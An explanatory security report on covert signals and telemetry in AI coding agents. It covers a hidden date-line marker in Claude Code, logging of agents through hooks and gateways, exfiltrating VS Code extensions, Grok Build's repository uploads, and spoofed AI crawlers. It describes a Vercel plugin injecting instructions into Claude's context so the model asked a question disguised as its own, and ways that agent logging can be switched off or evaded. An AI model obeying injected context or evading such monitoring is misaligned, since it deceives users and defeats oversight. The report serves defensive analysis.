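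The programme is most useful to incident responders who get approval before an incident. Hugging Face's intruder moved through several internal systems over a single weekend, so even a two-day decision could come too late. A firm that investigates break-ins for clients needs a further approval, with a target of about a week. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still have requests wrongly refused. Even if a hosted model doesn't refuse, using it means sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. Hugging Face's advice about running a model on one's own machines therefore remains sensible even for those with approval.

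### A signal in the date line

Vetting helps with customers who are willing to identify themselves to the vendor. Resellers and the companies behind them don't want to be identified, so Anthropic tried to get information from the customer's side of the connection.

On 30 June 2026, a web developer who writes as Thereallo was checking Claude Code 2.1.196, then the current version, for privacy problems. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) showed that the program could alter one sentence it places in the system prompt: "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The change hid a signal in ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography.

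The program first reads a setting named ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which tells Claude Code where to send its requests. For most users, this setting is empty or contains Anthropic's own address, and the date line stays as it is. Any other address triggers the check, though such an address is often legitimate. *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, an analysis by the security company Penligent, points out that Anthropic's documentation recommends the same setting to companies that use a gateway.

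The program then compares the gateway's host name with two lists. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 entries on the first, a list of internet domains. They include Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and several services whose names suggest they resell access to Claude. The first entry is "cn", so every address under China's national domain matches. The second list holds eleven keywords, mostly the names of Chinese AI companies and their services, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot". A keyword matches anywhere in the host name, so an American company that ran DeepSeek's downloadable model behind its own gateway would also match if it put "deepseek" in the gateway's name.

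Both lists are lightly scrambled with base64, which writes data as plain letters and digits, and an operation that changes each character using the fixed number 91. Anyone with the program code can quickly reverse this, so in practice it only keeps the names from turning up in a simple text search.

The last input is the computer's time zone. The program checks whether it is Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two zones for mainland China.

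The results determine how the program writes the date line. The two host-name tests select one of four characters that look almost alike in most fonts:

| Host name on the domain list? | Keyword in the host name? | Character in "Today's" |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Ordinary apostrophe (U+0027) |
| Yes | No | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) |
| No | Yes | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) |
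| Yes | Yes | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) |

The codes in brackets are the characters' numbers in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character. A program that receives the text reads these numbers, so it can easily tell the four characters apart. In a Chinese time zone, the date format also changes from 2026-06-30 to 2026/06/30.

The apostrophe has four possible forms, so it encodes the answers to two yes-or-no questions, or two bits. The separator has two forms and encodes a third bit. Together they give 4 × 2 = 8 possible date lines, one of which is the ordinary line with a plain apostrophe and hyphens. A request through a gateway that matches neither list, from a computer outside the two zones, has the same date line as a request sent directly to Anthropic. The marker could therefore single out suspicious gateways but could not identify gateways in general.

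Schmalbach rebuilt the function and ran it on sample addresses. With DeepSeek's own API address and a computer on Berlin time, it produced the modifier letter apostrophe and hyphens. With a Chinese address containing "deepseek" and Shanghai time, it produced the prime and slashes.

None of this would have set off endpoint detection, because the program started no new process, opened no extra connection and read no protected file. It only changed how a sentence was written in a request it would have sent anyway. The gateway operator had the best chance of noticing, but only by checking the character codes, since the date would look normal to a person reading the log. An analyst who found the program's code without knowing whose it was could reasonably have suspected malware, which also scrambles lists of addresses, checks a computer's region and hides signals in ordinary traffic.

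### What the code proves, and what happened on Anthropic's servers

The copy of Claude Code that Thereallo examined carried Anthropic's digital signature, which rules out a tampered version. Its code shows what the program read, how it encoded the result and where it put the sentence. *Claude Code hidden signal explained*, on the minor site Agentpedia, reports that a second researcher, Adnane Khan, confirmed the marker in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196.

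Schmalbach notes that the marker did not look up the computer's internet address, inspect its network connections or search for VPN software. There is also no sign that it copied files, took credentials or accepted commands from outside. It classified the route a request took and added the time zone only when that route was unusual, so a user in China who reached Anthropic's normal address through a VPN would have sent an unmarked date line. Headlines about a tracker for "Chinese users" are therefore too broad.

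Three bits cannot identify a person, but the rest of the request might. In the code that Thereallo published, the function that builds this part of the prompt can also add a line with the user's email address, so a marked request could arrive with the address beside the marker. That line was there for the model's use, and nothing in the code connects it to the marker.

Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, so what happened after the request left the computer has to be inferred. The date line went first to the gateway, and Schmalbach points out that Anthropic would receive the marker only if the gateway passed on the full prompt. A developer who used Claude Code with DeepSeek's own model would normally have sent the marker to DeepSeek, and Anthropic might never have seen it. A reseller of real access to Claude has to forward requests to Anthropic. If it forwarded prompts unchanged, the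 marker would have arrived under the reseller's own account, where Anthropic could have seen a steady stream of marked date lines.

Thereallo assumed that Anthropic's servers read the marker. Penligent calls this a reasonable inference, as Anthropic has released no server code or logs that could confirm it. Anthropic's engineer later said the marker was meant to stop resellers, which makes the inference strong, since an unread marker would have stopped nobody. It is still unknown how often marked requests arrived, how long Anthropic kept the result, and whether it closed any accounts because of it. The retention terms for prompts presumably covered the marker, since it was part of the prompt. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* states as fact that Anthropic could read the signal instantly. That was technically possible, but the published evidence doesn't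 show that Anthropic did so.

### March or April

Accounts of the start date differ by a few days or weeks. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called the marker an experiment "we launched in March". The Decoder credits the first report to a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, and follows that user in dating the marker to version 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on 2 April. Schmalbach's comparison of versions supports April, because version 2.1.90 inserts a plain date and 2.1.91 calls the function that can alter the line.

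The marker therefore reached users on 2 April. The engineer's "March" may refer to the decision, internal use or work on the servers, or may be an imprecise recollection. Nobody has produced a released version from March that contains the marker.

The April date also rules out two explanations of Anthropic's motive, because both rely on events more than two months after the first marked version. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests that US restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models on 12 June may have prompted the marker. McCann (2026), in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*, links it to Anthropic's accusation in June that Alibaba had run a distillation campaign. The February announcement about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax is a better fit, and the keyword list names all three.

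Shihipar announced the removal soon after the reports appeared. Agentpedia lists 2.1.197 as the first version without the marker and dates its release to 1 July, though other accounts give 2 July. The release notes for 2.1.91 and 2.1.197 did not mention the marker.

### An anti-abuse experiment or a security backdoor

Anthropic's explanation came mainly from posts on X by its engineer Shihipar, who said the experiment was meant to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation. Shihipar added that the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove the marker for some time. Outsiders can't check whether the team had meant to remove it, but the marker's stated purpose is plausible given the lists. AFP's *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the marker used the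 device's time zone and whether a request went through a domain with ties to an unsupported region or a known problematic entity.

On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, a platform affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned that the same code carried "security backdoor risks, posing a severe threat". It advised organisations to check their computers at once and to remove Claude Code or upgrade to a clean version. McCann gives the affected range as 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, which agrees with Schmalbach's comparison and with the removal in 2.1.197. According to McCann, the database also alleged that the mechanisms could collect users' identity, location and details of their machines. The time zone roughly indicates location, but nothing in the published marker code supports the claim that it collects identity or machine details.

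Alibaba had already put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software in a memo to employees, citing "back-door risks". CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) dates the company's ban from 10 July. McCann credits Alibaba's engineers with finding the marker, but the other accounts name independent developers who published their findings before the ban.

Alibaba had other reasons to avoid the tool. Anthropic had accused it of a large distillation campaign weeks earlier, and Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese companies from using Claude. Belanger cites an anonymous source who told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking those terms. The ban shows that Alibaba considered the tool risky to use, which would have been true even if the marker only checked for resellers.

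Thereallo's criticism was narrower than the government's or the company's alarm. Thereallo called the marker "not a malicious feature" and accepted that detecting unauthorised resellers made sense, but objected to hiding the signal in a program that can read a developer's files and run commands. Thereallo argued that this concealment makes Anthropic's other privacy promises harder to believe, and that the burden falls on developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups, because a determined reseller could avoid the marker. Nobody has shown that these developers were penalised, so the burden Thereallo could demonstrate was being classified without notice.

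### Whether "backdoor" is the right word

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that bypasses normal access controls or gives someone unauthorised access to a system, such as a secret administrator account, a built-in password or a program that waits for remote commands. Penligent tested the marker against this definition and found no bypassed login, remote control, lasting access, or theft of files or credentials. The marker only sent out a small amount of information.

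Like a backdoor, the marker was concealed. Its critics could also argue that Claude Code already had the access a backdoor would provide. LegitMichel777 stressed that the program has full access to the user's files and command shell, so a vendor willing to hide one function might hide a worse one. That is a reason to examine the program closely, but it applies to any software that has such access and receives updates from its maker, and it doesn't make the marker itself a means of entry.

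"Spyware" comes closer, since the program passed on information about the user's set-up without the user's knowledge. Schmalbach still considered that label unproven and preferred "covert route fingerprinting", which describes what the code did without guessing at its use. The label matters because a team that believes it has found a backdoor isolates the computer, replaces its credentials and looks for an intruder. A team that found the marker instead had reason to upgrade Claude Code, review what its gateway forwards and ask Anthropic for an explanation.

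### What an open field would have changed

Thereallo proposed that Claude Code send the same information in a named and documented field. Software already reports other usage data this way, and administrators can switch much of it off. In Penligent's version, a request would include an entry showing that the client uses a custom gateway and giving the gateway's category. An engineer inspecting the request would understand the entry, a privacy officer could include it in the company's records, and a company gateway could remove it.

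A reseller's gateway could remove a documented field too, so the field would mostly have identified gateways whose operators had nothing to hide. The hidden marker worked better against resellers until someone noticed it, because a gateway that forwarded the prompt unchanged also forwarded the apostrophe. This is a good argument for secrecy, and Penligent accepts that vendors need not publish their detection rules. But the secrecy, which lasted from 2 April to 30 June, was hard to maintain in a program that runs on customers' computers, where developers can take it apart.

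Anthropic could have disclosed the practice without the details. Schmalbach suggests a notice that prompts may include routing metadata. The notice would have alerted resellers, and the marker might have lasted less than three months. But a developer who noticed a strange apostrophe could have connected it to the notice and asked Anthropic about it. Without a notice, the people who found the marker had to take the program apart to tell whether it was a vendor's anti-abuse check or a sign of tampering or malware, and they still had to infer its purpose from a list of domain names.

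According to Malwarebytes, Anthropic had removed the marker by 7 July but had not publicly explained in detail what its servers did with it. Malwarebytes recommends that developers capture complete requests from AI tools in a test environment and search them for unusual Unicode characters.

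## Telling company telemetry from data theft

The marker in Claude Code added three bits to a request that the program would have sent anyway. An employer that logs its agents collects far more, which can include every command an agent runs and the path of every file it opens. Spyware on the same laptop can send out similar data, so an analyst needs to know how ordinary logging works before judging a particular data stream.

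### How organisations record their agents

Many agents can export records of their activity in OpenTelemetry, a common format for software monitoring data. The records include log entries, measurements such as the amount of text a model has processed, and traces, which record one task as a tree of timed steps. The company runs a collector to receive them and puts its address in the agent's settings. This stream is separate from the data the agent sends to its vendor. Anthropic, for example, lets a company block Claude Code's non-essential traffic and still receive user survey ratings on its own collector.

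Hooks give an organisation more control over what it records. A hook is a command that the agent software runs at a fixed point, such as before a shell command or after a file edit. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company used hooks to log Cursor on its own developers' computers. At each step, Cursor starts a script of about 280 lines and passes it a description of the event. The script adds a line to a log file, and the monitoring program already on each computer sends the log to a central database. Cursor waits for the hook's answer before it runs a command or reads a file, so a hook can also block the step. Elastic's script always allows the step before doing anything else, so that a logging fault cannot hold up a developer.

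A gateway records the prompts and replies that pass between an agent and a model. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, sells one that works with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. According to Vercel, a team changes the address and key in each agent's settings and then gets full traces of the requests in one place. If the gateway uses one key for everybody, the model's vendor cannot tell the users apart. *Security*, from xAI (an AI company that now calls itself SpaceXSI), therefore asks gateway operators to attach a stable code for each user, made from an internal identifier and never from a name or email address.

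Network inspection can cover agents that bypass the gateway, but the organisation has to decrypt the traffic to read it. It installs its own certificate on its computers so that they trust a proxy that decrypts, examines and re-encrypts each connection. The agent also has to accept that certificate. xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, did so, according to Tech Dev Notes' *pages/build/enterprise.md* (2026), an archived copy of xAI's June documentation.

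### One session in two sets of records

Elastic's sample log entry records Cursor running a project's tests on a developer's Mac. The table below expands that entry into a short, invented session, using the fields Elastic collects.

| Step | What endpoint detection records | What the hook log records |
|---|---|---|
| The session begins | Cursor starts under the developer's account | Session number, user, computer, model, and whether the agent runs in the editor or on the command line |
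| The agent reads a settings file | Often nothing, because Cursor opens the file itself | The file's path |
| The agent runs the tests | Cursor starts a shell, and the shell starts the test program | The command, marked as a tool call, with the session number |
| The agent queries an outside tool server | An encrypted connection to an unfamiliar address | The name of the server and the tool |
| The agent edits a file | Perhaps a file change made by Cursor | The file's path and the session number |

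The hook log records that the agent issued the test command. Endpoint records are weaker evidence, because the developer's own commands run under the same account. Process ancestry often points to an agent, but a developer typing into a terminal inside Cursor's editor can leave a similar process tree. Elastic considers it impossible to establish from endpoint records that the agent issued a command, which is a little too strong. The session number links the steps even when other work on the laptop falls between them.

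The log also records steps that start no process. In Elastic's data, file reads outnumbered shell commands by roughly four to one, so a record of processes alone would miss most of what the agents did. Agents routinely read .env files, which hold a project's settings and often its passwords. Elastic's example of a normal level is about four such reads a day on one computer. Twenty in an hour, outside the project the agent is working on, would be worth investigating. An analyst needs the log to set that threshold.

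Elastic deliberately does not collect prompts, model replies or file contents, so the log cannot show whether the tests came from the developer's request or a planted instruction.

### What the agents' own logs miss

Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) reports a field test in which researchers gave five agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Cowork) the same task and captured what they exported to a collector over six sessions. Kovrr sells a product that combines agent logs with other records, so it benefits from showing that agent logs alone are not enough. Elastic's list of weaknesses in its Cursor project is more persuasive because it counts against products Elastic sells, the database and monitoring program behind the project.

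Kovrr and Elastic both found that the developers being monitored can control what is recorded. All five agents in Kovrr's test read their logging settings from a file or variable that the developer can change, and an agent with logging switched off sends no telemetry. A developer with administrator rights can remove Elastic's hooks or edit its script, and on a Mac the user can alter the log file before it leaves the computer. Administrators can now impose the settings for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot centrally, but Kovrr did not test whether a developer could get around that.

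Missing telemetry can also have innocent causes. Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts, so Elastic's deployment tool reported success on machines that were still sending nothing. A space in a folder name also prevented the script from running, and no error message appeared. Elastic's remedy is to compare the log with a separate inventory of installed agents and investigate any active computer that has an agent but no events.

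Kovrr warns that sampling can drop records, but does not report that any of the five agents lost records this way. The tracing method behind OpenTelemetry comes from Dapper, a Google system described in 2010 that kept one trace in 1,024. That rate is enough to find a recurring delay, but it would discard about 99.9% of the records an investigator might need. The risk arises when owners set up collectors for performance monitoring and later rely on them as evidence.

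Identity causes more trouble in practice. The agents use different names for the same facts. Depending on the agent, between 5% and 100% of the fields attached to its traces used the standard's vocabulary for AI, so a search written for one agent can return nothing for another without giving an error. For Copilot and Gemini CLI, an organisation has to build a table linking the identifiers in the log to its staff before it can attribute an action to anyone. Where several agents share one service account, even a complete log only narrows an action down to a group of possible users. Elastic has a further gap on Linux computers, where Cursor's management console delivers the hooks, so a developer who signs in with a personal Cursor account never receives them.

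Four of the five agents recorded whether someone had approved a step, which bears directly on whether it was authorised. Gemini CLI went furthest by distinguishing a person's approval from an automatic one. Copilot CLI, which followed the standard most closely, recorded no approvals, and the standard has no field for them.

An agent's log is also a better record of what the agent attempted than of what resulted. Codex exported both the shell command and everything the command printed. Kovrr points out that a command deleting a file from a company's live storage would leave the same kind of record as the harmless test command. The storage provider's log shows whether the file is gone and whether the account had permission to delete it. An investigator needs both logs and an identifier that appears in each. Kovrr cautions that none of its test agents was trying to avoid being recorded.

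### Working assistants that copied developers' files

The security company Koi found two VS Code extensions that worked as advertised but also copied their users' files. ChatGPT - 中文版 had 1.35 million installs and ChatMoss had 150,000, and both were still in the official marketplace when Koi published its findings. Install counts include repeat installations and abandoned computers, so the number of people affected is probably lower. Koi sells checks on extensions, but it published the extensions' identifiers, so other researchers can examine the same code.

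Both extensions answered questions about code and completed lines as the user typed. To complete a line, they sent about 20 lines around the cursor to an AI server, as such assistants must. They also read every file the user opened in full, encoded it and passed it to a hidden page inside the editor, and repeated this after each edit. The server could also request up to 50 files from the project at any time, without any action by the user. The hidden zero-pixel page loaded four commercial analytics services that can profile a visitor. According to Koi, the code and files went to servers in China.

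Koi suggests that the profiling helped the operators choose whose files to take. That is a guess about motive, and Koi does not report seeing the server send the 50-file request. Its report includes no reply from either publisher. The copying looks bad whatever the motive, because an assistant that completes lines does not need every file its user opens.

This theft would have been hard to spot on the laptop. VS Code runs extensions in its own processes, so endpoint detection would show a trusted editor making encrypted connections, as it would for any online assistant. Alerts for password decryption or unusual shells would not have fired.

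### xAI's uploads of whole repositories

Grok Build, xAI's command-line agent, also did useful work but sent out far more data than the work required. For *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the independent researcher cereblab (2026) ran version 0.2.93 on a private Mac and routed its traffic through a decrypting proxy, using files that contained invented passwords and unique marker words.

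In one run, the agent read a file of invented passwords and sent them unaltered in its request to the model. The program also uploaded them to separate storage in an archive. The model request was normal, because any agent that uses a remote model has to send it the files it reads, although a filter could have removed the passwords.

In another run, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and open no files. The program still uploaded the entire repository, the folder that holds a project's files and the history of their changes. When cereblab rebuilt the project from the captured upload, it found the marker word in a file the agent had never opened. A second, unrelated project gave the same result. In an earlier run, on a 12 GB repository of random files, the program sent 192 KB in requests to the model. Its storage upload had reached 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much, and was still running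 when cereblab stopped the capture.

Both streams went to the same xAI host. The June documentation listed that host as necessary for reaching the model and fetching settings, so a company that followed the documentation would have let the uploads through its firewall. Without decrypting the traffic, its network staff would have seen a large volume of data going to an approved address. The documentation described a session in six phases but didn't mention a repository upload, and cereblab found no mention of one in the installation and quick-start guides. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code.

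cereblab turned off the setting "Improve the model", and the uploads continued. In July, xAI added a command, /privacy, and cereblab found that it changes what the company keeps and does not limit what the program sends. cereblab had not tried every combination of settings and does not claim that no setting could have stopped the uploads.

xAI responded in stages. On 13 July, the unchanged program stopped uploading because xAI's server had begun to send it a new setting. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company said it never kept code from customers with zero-retention agreements, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to delete everything uploaded until then. A fuller statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, said that the early test version kept data by default, that the company had ended this on 12 July, and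 that it had always respected a user's choice to disable uploads. That last claim is hard to square with cereblab's test, unless the company meant a different setting.

xAI also published the program's source code. Willison found remnants of the upload functions in it, apparently disabled, and had seen no official explanation of why the program uploaded whole folders. The likeliest purpose is product development. The storage area's name referred to session traces, and the company's current terms say that Grok Build shows a screen asking to keep data "to improve the product and model". cereblab proved transmission and storage, but not that xAI trained a model on the code. Axios adds that nobody outside the company knows how many users the uploads affected or how customers could check the deletion.

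### Vercel's record of every command

Vercel offers a plugin that gives coding agents information about its products. A developer, Akshay Chugh, was using Claude Code on a project unrelated to Vercel when a question appeared asking him to share his prompts. TechRadar's *'That felt wrong'* reports that Chugh then found, from the plugin's source code, that the plugin had inserted instructions into Claude's context telling it to ask the question and run a command that stored the answer. The question looked to the user like it came from Claude Code itself.

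The plugin collected prompts only from users who agreed, though it is commonly described as taking everyone's. But it sent Vercel the full text of every shell command the agent ran, in every project, without asking. At the start of each session, it also sent a device identifier and details of the operating system and installed tools. The consent question described the data the plugin already collected as anonymous usage data, such as the tools used. The plugin could recognise Vercel projects but did not use this to limit what it sent.

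andrewqu, a Vercel engineer who had worked on the plugin, replied on the discussion site Hacker News and confirmed most of this. The plugin was active in every project by design, because Vercel also wanted to help people who were starting new ones. The data was anonymous because it carried only a random identifier, and a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, turned off all telemetry. The engineer blamed the odd form of the question on the limits of Claude Code's plugin system and accepted that some of the measures may have seemed "a little aggressive".

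Other users objected that commands can contain passwords, email addresses and file paths, which a random identifier does not remove. They were right, so a team that had used the plugin had reason to replace any password that might have passed through a command. Vercel had said in its launch note that the plugin observed file edits and terminal commands, but had presented this as a way to give the agent relevant advice.

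Vercel has since cut back the collection. Its documentation of 29 July 2026 says the plugin collects no prompts, shell commands or tool calls. By default, the plugin sends one message a day, which is used to count active users, and also sends the name of each Vercel skill an agent loads. The same variable switches off both.

### Five tests for an outbound stream

Elastic and Vercel both collected the full text of agents' shell commands, but Elastic was an employer recording its own computers after telling its staff, while Vercel was an outside supplier that had not asked permission. A single captured event would not reveal this difference. The table applies five tests to the four cases, treating Grok Build and the Vercel plugin as they were before the companies changed them.

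| Test | Elastic's logging of Cursor | The two VS Code extensions | Grok Build 0.2.93 | Vercel plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data? | The employer | The extensions' operators, on servers in China | xAI, in Google's cloud | Vercel |
| Do documents describe the collection? | Yes, on an internal page published before the rollout | No | Not in the setup guides or the June enterprise page | Only vaguely in the question users saw |
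| Can an administrator turn it off and confirm that? | Yes | Only by removing the extension, as far as Koi's findings go | The setting cereblab tried had no effect | Yes, according to Vercel |
| Does the scope match the purpose? | Broadly | No | No | No |
| Does the software hide it? | No | Yes, in an invisible page | No disguise, but no notice either | Partly, since the question looked like Claude Code's own |

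The recipient matters most, but an address alone often fails to identify it. Thousands of companies rent storage at the same Google hosts, and an employer's collector may be hosted by a cloud provider the analyst has never dealt with, so the analyst has to find out who owns the account. A genuine logging feature can also be used to steal data. Many agents take the collector's address from a file in the user's home folder, so an intruder who can edit that file could redirect the company's telemetry.

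Documentation is easy to check, but it can mislead an analyst. When Kovrr tested a claim that Copilot CLI would refuse to export data over an unencrypted connection, the program exported 407 KB, including prompts, without a warning. Elastic's internal page gave its staff genuine notice, but an outside investigator would not have found it. Documentation can also be published after the discovery. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) dates the section on Grok Build's privacy controls to 28 July, more than two weeks after cereblab's findings. An analyst should therefore look for the version that was current when the data left.

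The most useful experiment is to turn a stream off and measure the result. The analyst records the traffic during a task, changes the setting, repeats the task and compares. The measurement has to cover the whole computer. cereblab at first concluded that the large uploads had failed, because a tool that counted one process's traffic showed less than 1 MB. A separate process was doing the uploading, and some of the data went directly to Google. The result can also become outdated. CyberInsider notes that xAI could reverse its remote switch at any time. A stream that a user cannot turn off may still be legitimate, because employers lock security logging settings so that staff cannot disable it.

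The clearest evidence against Grok Build came from comparing what it uploaded with what its task required. It uploaded a whole project when its only task was to reply "OK". But the size of an upload can mislead. *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, a comparison by Arize, which sells monitoring for AI systems, notes that Cursor also uploads a project's code if the user enables indexing, which lets the agent search it. Cursor documents this and discards the plain text afterwards. A thief who wants one access key needs to send only a few dozen characters. Purposes can also be stretched. Vercel's wish to help with new projects would justify watching almost any project, so the test works best against a purpose that the supplier stated before anyone complained.

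Concealment is strong evidence against the two extensions, since an invisible page inside an editor has no obvious use to the person editing. But legitimate software can also hide things, as Anthropic's date marker did. Some honest deployments also look suspicious. Elastic put its whole logging script, compressed and encoded, inside the hook command to reach Linux computers that its management tools didn't cover. When an agent first triggers the hook, the command decodes the script, writes it to the user's folder and runs it, which is also how much malware installs itself. The command checks the script against a fixed fingerprint before running it, but a match shows only that the script is the one its sender intended.

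This test does not work for covert employee monitoring. An employer may secretly record a worker it suspects of selling source code, with approval from its lawyers and a valid licence for the software. The program would hide its files, resist removal and send screenshots to an outside supplier, much as spyware does. Whether the employer may do this depends on privacy and employment law, and the laptop holds no record of the decision. The IT help desk might truthfully say it knows nothing about the program, because the employer told only a few people. An analyst who finds it should check with whoever can approve covert monitoring, usually the legal or security leadership, before removing anything or asking the laptop's user.

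## Identifying agents from their visits to a website

A website operator sees a visit as a series of requests from a network address. If the visitor loads the page in a browser, a script can also read the browser's traits and record what the visitor does on the page. The operator has to judge from this evidence whether the visitor is a person, a crawler (a program that collects pages in bulk), somebody's agent or an attacker. The operator cannot inspect the visitor's machine or ask a legal department about the program, as an analyst could after finding an odd program on a company laptop.

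Ahmed, whose company sells detection, told Help Net Security that agents differ in how openly they identify themselves. Declared agents give their name in the user-agent string or in a signed header. Undeclared agents give no name but leave the usual traces of browser automation. Disguised agents change their name or browser traits to pass for ordinary visitors. In Ahmed's view, tools that only decide between "human" and "bot" often miss undeclared agents and almost always miss disguised ones. Some attack scripts also get in because they carry the name of a well-known agent.

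### Claimed names

AI companies publish the names of their crawlers so that websites can admit or refuse them. Many sites do this in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Any visitor can easily copy a crawler's name and can benefit from doing so, since some sites exempt familiar AI crawlers from checks or allow them more requests.

*AI Bot Cosplay*, from the web firewall vendor Fastly, covers traffic to its customers' sites on a single day, 23 September 2026. Fastly saw about 6.3 million requests that claimed to come from AI bots, failed a check of their network address and probed for private files, mostly .env files. They came from nearly 10,200 addresses, but roughly 1,600 of these sent 94% of the requests, almost all from one cloud provider. Most of the 1,600 rotated through the same dozen bot names and used the same list of 96 file names. Most of the requests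 therefore belonged to one campaign, which reached more than 100,000 sites. Fastly adds that most AI bot traffic on its network is genuine.

Other vendors' figures differ too much for any of them to serve as a rate for the web as a whole. TechIntelPro reports that the bot-protection company DataDome found nearly 2.4% of requests naming PerplexityBot, the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity, to be fake, the highest share for any bot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that Cequence, another seller of bot protection, found that 63% of visits made under the names of Perplexity's agents were probing for secrets. Cequence cautions that this figure does not implicate Perplexity. DataDome and Cequence protect different customers and counted different things. Cequence blocked 37,917 visits probing for secrets under all agents' names in six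 months, while Fastly recorded that many requests in about nine minutes of its one day of data.

Impostors also try to log in. Over one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent, according to Cequence figures in Help Net Security. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. Cequence concluded that attackers were trying stolen pairs of usernames and passwords in bulk. A badly configured agent can also fail to log in repeatedly, but this traffic was about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. The diagnosis was based on the volume, the single target and the failure of every visit, and the agent's name didn't help.

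### Network addresses

A visitor can fake its name more easily than its network address. The server sends its reply to that address, so the visitor has to control a machine there or route its traffic through one. AI companies publish the address ranges of their crawlers, so a site can check whether a request that names a crawler comes from an address in that crawler's ranges.

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise saw six crawler names belonging to four AI companies arrive from the same 824 IP addresses, in matching volumes, between 28 July and 23 August 2026. None of the addresses was in the companies' published ranges. All six names also shared one client fingerprint, which had appeared with more than 1,500 different user-agent strings in the previous 90 days. Real crawlers from rival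 companies would be unlikely to share software, addresses and daily volume, so this is convincing evidence of a single operator or tool.

Anthropic's genuine crawler requested robots.txt more often than any other file and never requested credential files, while the impostors never requested robots.txt. GreyNoise could not tell whether any site had returned a file, and it did not say who was responsible.

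The address check works well for crawlers because the vendor runs them on its own machines. It helps much less with agents that run on their users' computers. TollBit, which helps publishers charge for AI access, reports in *State of the AI Bots* that Perplexity's Comet browser appears to fetch pages from the user's own desktop, so its requests carry a home IP address and Chrome's user-agent string.

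Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, measured how much a visitor's IP address reveals. In January and February 2026, they set up test websites behind various anti-bot measures and visited them with 12 tools, including six AI agents, simple download programs and ordinary browser automation. They also visited the sites themselves for comparison. Agents running on the researchers' computers had the researchers' addresses. The addresses of cloud agents depended on the operator. A reputation service marked 88% of ChatGPT Agent's visits as coming from data centres. The cloud versions of Skyvern and Browser Use, two agents for automating websites, each used more than 30 networks and hardly ever looked like data-centre traffic, because their operators route visits through rented home connections.

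A classifier that used only the visitor's IP address and network provider identified the right kind of visitor in about 60% of visits. An address with a good reputation can also keep an obvious bot from being blocked. Cloudflare's free protection let simple download programs through even though they identified themselves, and Fayolle and colleagues believe this was because the visits came from a university address.

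Blocking addresses one network at a time does not work against a spread-out operator. GreyNoise found its 824 addresses in 795 separate network blocks.

### Connection and browser traits

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it first sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The list's contents and order depend on the software, and analysts condense them into a short code that serves as a fingerprint. A site receives the list before it sends a page, so it can check every visitor, including those that never run a script.

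The fingerprint separates browsers from programs that merely download pages, but it is much worse at separating agents from people, because most agents use a real browser and so have that browser's fingerprint. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents on their own computers often had the same fingerprints as the browsers the researchers used by hand. With the fingerprint alone, their classifier was right only 45% of the time. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, which the classifier always recognised because its connection differed from every other tool's.

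In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested six agents, three conventional crawlers and 30 people on a website they had built. They found the connections of the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents almost identical. The clearest difference between agents' connections was the order in which they listed encryption methods, which probably depended on whether the host computer's processor speeds up one of those methods. A classifier that relies on this order may therefore be detecting a type of rented server, and an agent could change this fingerprint by moving to another machine.

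Request headers, the lines of information sent with each request, are easier to change, but agents often change them inconsistently. Kang and colleagues found that AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, named Microsoft Edge in one header and an automated version of Chrome in another. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent combinations of headers that no real browser would produce.

A script on the page can read further traits, such as screen size, installed fonts, time zone and the number of processor cores. Fayolle and colleagues found ChatGPT Agent using a 1280 × 960 screen and 13 cores, and another team, whose experiment is described below, independently recorded the same values. An operator can easily change any one of these traits, but making them all agree is harder, and the "stealth" modes that some agents offer can add inconsistencies. Crawl4AI, an open-source crawling agent,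 sent an older browser version in its headers while a script on the page could still read the real one. Its stealth mode also showed a permission setting that browsers do not have.

Examining many visits together can reveal disguised agents that no single visit would. In September, a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, and the next day a new stream of automated traffic appeared at a large telecom carrier. Help Net Security, citing Cequence's data, reports that this traffic grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while identifying themselves as an ordinary desktop browser.

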